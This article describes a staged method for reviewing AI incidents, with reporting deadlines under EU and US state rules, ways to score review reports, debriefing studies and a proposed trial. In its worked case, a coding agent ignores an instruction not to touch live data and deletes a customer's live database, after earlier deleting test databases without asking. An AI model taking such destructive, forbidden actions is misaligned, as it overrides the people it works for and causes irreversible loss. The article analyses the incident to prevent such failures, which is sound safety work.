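| 1. Contain and preserve | Engineers on call | Day 1, 2 hours | Harm stopped; logs, model version and settings saved | A record that existed when the alarm went off has gone |
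| 2. Choose the level of review | Incident lead and a lawyer | Day 1, 1 hour | Level of review, legal deadlines, time the company learned of the incident | Nobody can say who knew first |
| 3. Set the scope | Outside facilitator and someone with no part in the decisions | Day 1, 1 hour | Dates, questions and list of people | The list stops at the engineer closest to the harm |
| 4. Collect separate accounts | Everyone who saw or decided something | Day 1, 30 minutes each | Locked accounts | Two accounts share the same phrases |
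| 5. Build the timeline | Two sorters who don't know the suspected causes, then the group | Days 2–3, a day each and a one-hour meeting | Frozen timeline, with gaps and disagreements | An entry has no source |
| 6. Talk privately | Facilitator and each person who agrees | Day 4, 20 minutes each | Statements approved by the speakers | Every worry on record is one that came true |
| 7. Find causes | Two engineers who know the system and one who doesn't | Days 7–9, two days each | Causes marked "known" or "potential", with the tests | The team tested only its first idea |
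| 8. Judge decisions | Two people with no part in them | Day 10, half a day each | A verdict on each decision, with the evidence available then | A verdict depends on something nobody could have known |
| 9. Draw conclusions and plan | Everyone from step 4, the facilitator and whoever will do the work | Day 11, 90 minutes | Conclusions, and actions with an owner, a date and a test | An action matches no cause, or amounts to "be more careful" |
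| 10. Write the report | Facilitator, with comments from everyone | Day 14, a day | Report, dissents and a list of what nobody examined | A manager has edited a dissent |
| 11. Follow up | Someone outside the team | Day 60, 2 hours | Result of each test | Nobody ran the tests |

Finding the causes takes the most time. If it takes longer than three days, the team should release the timeline when it is ready and add the causes later.

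### The deleted database, step by step

On Tuesday afternoon, the engineers on call restore the previous version of the agent and stop the automatic deletion of logs. Eight people write accounts before going home: the product manager who approved the release, the two engineers who built it, the tester, the two engineers on call and two support workers. The product manager remembers that the release skipped the prompt only for reading and editing files, but one of the engineers remembers a longer list of routine commands.

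On Wednesday, the sorters find the list in the release's settings, and it includes deleting databases. They add the setting to the timeline as a machine record and keep both memories beside it. They put "The agent ignored the shop's instructions" on the list of opinions. In the timeline, they write instead that the agent's input included an instruction not to touch live data, that its reasoning trace at 14:05 contains the words "these look unused", and that it sent a deletion command to the live database at 14:06.

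On Friday, one of the support workers tells the facilitator that two complaints from the previous week had bothered her. Customers with early access to the release had written that the agent deleted test databases without asking. She had closed both complaints because the customers had lost nothing they needed. The facilitator finds the complaints in the support system and, with her agreement, adds them to the timeline with a date and a reason.

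The following week, the engineers rerun the task in a copy of the shop's system, 20 times for each version. With the new release, the agent deletes the live database in 7 of the 20 runs. With the old one, it tries to do so in 6, but the prompt appears each time and a person can refuse. The agent is therefore about equally likely to make the mistake with either release. When the engineers remove the live database's password from the shop's settings file, the agent never reaches the live data.

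The team marks the missing prompt and the exposed password as known causes. One engineer had suggested that a long conversation pushed the shop's instruction out of the agent's input, but the team rejects that explanation because the saved input still contains the instruction. The team records that it does not know why the agent disregarded the instruction.

On Thursday, two engineers from another department judge the release. The decision-time record shows that users had been clicking through about 40 prompts a day and that the agent had run 500 test commands without a serious mistake. The engineers find that cutting the number of prompts was reasonable, but that treating deletion as routine was a weak decision, because none of the 500 commands had deleted anything. The support worker had followed her instructions, which dealt only with lost data.

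The group meets on Friday for Gibbs's last three stages. Its general conclusion is that a test without irreversible commands can't show whether skipping the prompt for them is safe. Its specific conclusions about the company's own habits are that the release form has no place to list commands users can't undo, and that support staff have nowhere to record a near miss.

The lead engineer agrees to add that list to the form, restore the prompt for every kind of deletion, and have the agent attempt 200 deletions. If the prompt appears every time, the team can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1.5% of cases like those in the test. The support manager will create a category for near misses, and a colleague will send in five practice complaints to see whether staff use it. The product manager's personal plan is to read the full list of commands before she approves another release, and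 she doesn't have to share this plan.

### Reporting deadlines

The lawyer in step 2 has to work from rules that changed during 2026 and will change again in January.

| Rules | Who must report | Time allowed for the first report | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Yes |
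| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Apparently not in practice, since the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| California | Developers of frontier models | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, otherwise 15 days | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
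| New York | Developers of frontier models | 24 hours for the same risk, otherwise 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the Code's two-day and fifteen-day limits, and BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the five-day limit. A signatory would be wise to report a death within the Act's ten days.

How Article 73 applies is less clear. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start on 2 December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Until then, Article 73 seems to bind almost nobody. Once its duties begin, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), providers that also developed the general-purpose model underlying their system will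 report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. Many coding agents are built this way.

California's law took effect at the start of the year (CalMatters, 2025). New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will be much tighter. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by 1 January, when New York's law takes effect. Illinois has also passed reporting requirements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

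In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The incident lead should therefore write down who learned what, and when.

A team can meet these deadlines without rushing its analysis, because a first report is mostly description. California's law, as reproduced by CounselStack, lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's list is the same, and both states accept amended reports. On this schedule, a team has its logs saved and accounts locked within 24 hours, its timeline frozen within 72 hours, and its full report finished by the fifteenth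 day.

The European Commission's template requires more care to fill in. It has fields for the start, end and detection of an incident but, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, doesn't define them. "End" could mean when the company repaired the system or when the harm stopped. The team should state which it means and mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Early on, an honest answer to the question about the likely cause may be "not yet established", followed by the explanations the team is testing.

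Companies need to keep some of this evidence before anything goes wrong. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains the Commission's reasoning that signs of a coming incident are often scattered or overwritten by the time a provider notices the incident. Signatories to the Code must also record their key decisions about systemic risk, which could give reviewers part of the decision-time record.

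Both states exempt developers' incident reports from public-records requests, but officials may pass them on. New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who has just set up a unit to enforce the law. A guess about who was at fault could therefore reach an enforcement lawyer before the team has tested it. The developer's account may also not be the only one. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes California's confidential portal, where members of the public can report critical incidents too.

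The deleted database is not a critical safety incident in California, since nobody was hurt and there was no risk of catastrophe. If the developer has signed the Code and the model falls under it, the lawyer must decide whether nine hours of lost orders amount to serious damage to property. If so, the company has 15 days to report it. If the customer had run a power grid and the deletion had seriously disrupted supply, the company would have had two days.

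### Scoring two reports on the same incident

Suppose two teams have each reviewed the deletion. An independent engineer with the complete logs lists 40 relevant facts and checks both reports against them. Each correct statement covers a different fact on the list.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable statements | 30 | 20 |
| Correct statements | 27 | 19 |
| Accuracy | 27 ÷ 30 = 90% | 19 ÷ 20 = 95% |
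| Completeness | 27 ÷ 40 = 67.5% | 19 ÷ 40 = 47.5% |

Report B is more accurate, but it leaves out more than half of the relevant facts. A company that scored only accuracy would still prefer it. Scoring only completeness would encourage teams to add guesses, because wrong statements wouldn't lower their score.

With both measures, reviewers can weigh Report A's eight additional correct facts against its two additional errors. Most engineers would accept that trade-off, unless one of the errors would lead them to repair the wrong part of the system. One more error among Report B's 20 statements would also eliminate the difference in accuracy, since Report B would then be 90% accurate as well.

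Machine-learning researchers often combine two such measures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. Report A would get 77% and Report B 63%. The score helps rank many reports, but a team that sees only the combined figure can't tell whether it needs to check its facts or look for more of them. The engineer should also mark the most important facts before reading either report, because the time of the deletion matters more than the time of a routine status message.

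Causes need a separate score. If Report A also included the false statement that the customer had typed the deletion command, and the engineer counted it like any other statement, accuracy would fall only from 90% to 87%. A company that believed the statement might repair nothing, yet the error would lower accuracy no more than a wrong timestamp would. It is fairer to count how many of the listed causes are real and how many of the real causes are listed. The review established two causes, so a report that lists the missing prompt and a shortage of staff gets one out of two on both counts.

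Judgements have no answer key, so the engineer checks them against the record from the time of the decision and sees whether two people who read it independently reach the same verdict. A stricter test is to give other judges the same record but change the ending so that the shop recovers every order. If they judge the product manager less harshly, that suggests outcome bias.

### What trials of debriefing have measured

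Many studies have tested whether debriefing works, but they usually measure whether people do better next time. Two meta-analyses, by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli in 2013 and by Keiser and Arthur in 2021, pooled studies of how debriefing affects individual and team performance. Tierney (2018), in *The utilisation of a structured debriefing framework within the pre-hospital environment*, cites performance improvements of up to 25% compared with no debriefing.

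That is a good reason to hold debriefings, but it doesn't show that they produce accurate accounts. An ambulance crew might misunderstand why one emergency went badly and still handle the next one better because its members had agreed to speak up sooner.

In *Evaluation of two strategies for debriefing simulation in the development of skills*, Gamboa, Agudelo and colleagues (2018) used a sequence that resembles part of Gibbs's. They put 24 hospital staff into teams of three to practise resuscitating newborn babies. After each of three scenarios, the teams described what had happened, analysed it along with their feelings, and considered how to apply what they had learned. Half of them also watched a video of themselves. A reviewer who didn't know who had seen the video scored everyone's skills against a checklist.

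Both groups came close to full marks by the third scenario, and the 3.6-percentage-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. Video could still make a large difference to the accuracy of what people say about an event, but the researchers did not measure that. The stages also overlapped, because participants picked out correct decisions and errors while they described the scenario.

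Other trials have measured how people feel about the debriefing. Marynen, Garcia van Bijsterveld and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing two post-resuscitation debriefing frameworks*, had 40 doctors in Belgium lead teams through simulated cardiac arrests. Each doctor was meant to have two debriefings with each of two methods, DISCERN and Post-Code Pause. In DISCERN, the team discusses what went well and then what to improve. Post-Code Pause begins with 10 to 15 seconds of silence for the patient and gives more attention to emotions.

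After each debriefing, the doctors rated 20 statements from 1 to 5, such as that it had helped them clarify problems. Across 158 questionnaires, the averages were 4.16 for DISCERN and 4.15 for Post-Code Pause. The researchers hadn't calculated in advance how many doctors they needed, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference is narrow (−0.09 to 0.08), so the doctors evidently liked the two methods about equally.

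The scenarios followed scripts, and the researchers had decided beforehand whether each patient would recover. They were studying a different question, but their set-up would suit a study of accuracy very well, because researchers could ask the doctors to write down what happened and compare the answers with the script.

Tierney's own evaluation relied on participants' opinions. Paramedics used the "diamond" method in 24 debriefings after real emergencies, and 40 participants then answered questions about the results. Thirty-seven said the debriefing had identified good practice, and 33 said it had supported staff, but only 11 said it had identified near misses or errors. There may have been few errors to find, but nobody compared the debriefings with ambulance records, so we can't know how many errors the debriefings missed.

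Studies of Gibbs's cycle in nursing education have a similar limitation, since they typically look at how well students reflect or how their skills and confidence develop. A student can write a thoughtful reflection on something she has misremembered. For example, if a recording shows that the doctor mentioned an allergy twice but she recalls that he never did, she may still draw sensible lessons about asking questions.

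### The missing trial

A direct test would compare staged and unstaged reviews of the same simulated AI incidents. Researchers would keep a complete log of each incident and use it to list the known facts before any review began.

Teams of four would spend a morning running an invented company's coding agent. One member builds a release, another tests it, a third answers customers and the fourth watches for faults, so each sees a different part of what happens. Half of the teams choose the release settings themselves. Every option has a known weakness, which the researchers use to trigger a failure whatever the team chooses. These teams later review their own decisions. To give them a reason to defend their choices, the researchers tell them that a panel will rate those choices and award a bonus.

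Each of the other teams receives the settings that one of the self-review teams chose and experiences the same failure, so its members are also witnesses but have no decision of their own to defend. Comparing insiders with strangers instead would not separate the effect of responsibility from the effect of knowing the system.

In the afternoon, the researchers randomly assign teams within each half to one of two methods:

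- **Staged review.** Members write separate accounts, build a timeline of observations, look for causes and only then judge the decisions.
- **Unstaged review.** Members meet straight away and fill in an ordinary incident template in whatever order they like.

Both groups get three hours, a trained facilitator and the same incomplete set of logs. If the staged teams had more time, their reports might be better only because of the extra work. The logs must be incomplete because teams could otherwise copy the facts from them, and nearly every report would be accurate. About a quarter of the facts should be ones that only one team member saw.

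Scorers then split every report into single statements and shuffle them, so they can't tell which method produced each one. The researchers should decide in advance what counts as success. A sensible rule would be that staging must raise accuracy without lowering completeness by more than five percentage points. They would score statements about causes separately. To test judgements, they would tell half the teams in each group that a backup had saved all the data and the other half that the data was lost, then measure how much the outcome changes their verdicts under each method.

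#### How many people the trial needs

If people worked alone, the number needed in each group would be approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Paterson's debriefing experiment found an effect of about 0.88, which gives 15.7 ÷ 0.77, or about 20 people per group. But that experiment compared people who discussed a film with people who didn't, whereas every team in this trial would discuss the incident. Planning for half that effect is safer and requires about 80 people per group.

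People in the same team influence each other, so four teammates provide less information than four strangers. If *m* is the size of a team and *ρ* is the correlation between its members' scores, the number of people has to be multiplied by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With teams of four and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 1.9. The correlation is a guess, and a small pilot should measure it. If each team writes one joint report, the researchers get one score per team, however many people contributed.

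| Effect (*d*) | People working alone | Teams of four, each member's account scored | Teams of four, one joint report scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 21 people | 10 teams (40 people) | 21 teams (84 people) |
| 0.44 | 82 people | 39 teams (156 people) | 82 teams (328 people) |

These numbers are for each group, rounded up, so the trial needs twice as many in total. In the last column, *d* is the difference between the two groups' joint reports, measured in standard deviations of those reports. If joint reports vary less than individual accounts do, the same gain in percentage points gives a larger *d*, and the trial needs fewer teams.

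A study can easily end up much too small. Gamboa and colleagues arrived at 22 people by assuming improvements of 33% without the video and 90% with it, but two reasonable methods rarely differ that much. Their calculation also treated the participants as individuals, although they worked in teams of three.

Testing whether staging helps self-reviews less than other reviews would be harder, because it means comparing two differences. Detecting a gap between those differences takes four times as many teams as detecting an overall effect of the same size. With 164 teams writing joint reports, the trial could reliably detect an overall effect of 0.44, but only a gap of about 0.88 or more between the two kinds of review. The researchers should report their estimate of the gap with its uncertainty, and shouldn't treat a non-significant result as proof that staging works equally well for both.

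#### What the trial would leave open

The experiment lasts an afternoon and puts only a bonus at stake, so it is much less threatening than a lawsuit. If staging didn't help the self-review teams under these mild conditions, a developer would have little reason to expect it to help in a real dispute. If it did help, researchers would still need to test whether it also helps when people's careers are at risk.

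Because the trial would also test all the stages together, a positive result wouldn't show whether the later stages added anything to the separate accounts, which take only half an hour per person. To find out, the trial could include a third group that writes separate accounts and then holds an ordinary meeting. This would make the trial 50% larger, but it could save companies from adopting steps they don't need.

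A trial with 164 teams of four would take 656 people a full day each, which is expensive for a university. A large AI lab could run a cheaper version on its own minor incidents, which already outnumber the full reviews it can do. It could randomly assign each incident to a staged or unstaged short review, and an outsider with access to the complete logs would score the reports. The records would be less complete than in a simulation, and the lab would have to agree beforehand to publish whatever the result. But the reviewers would be real engineers, many of them explaining their own decisions.
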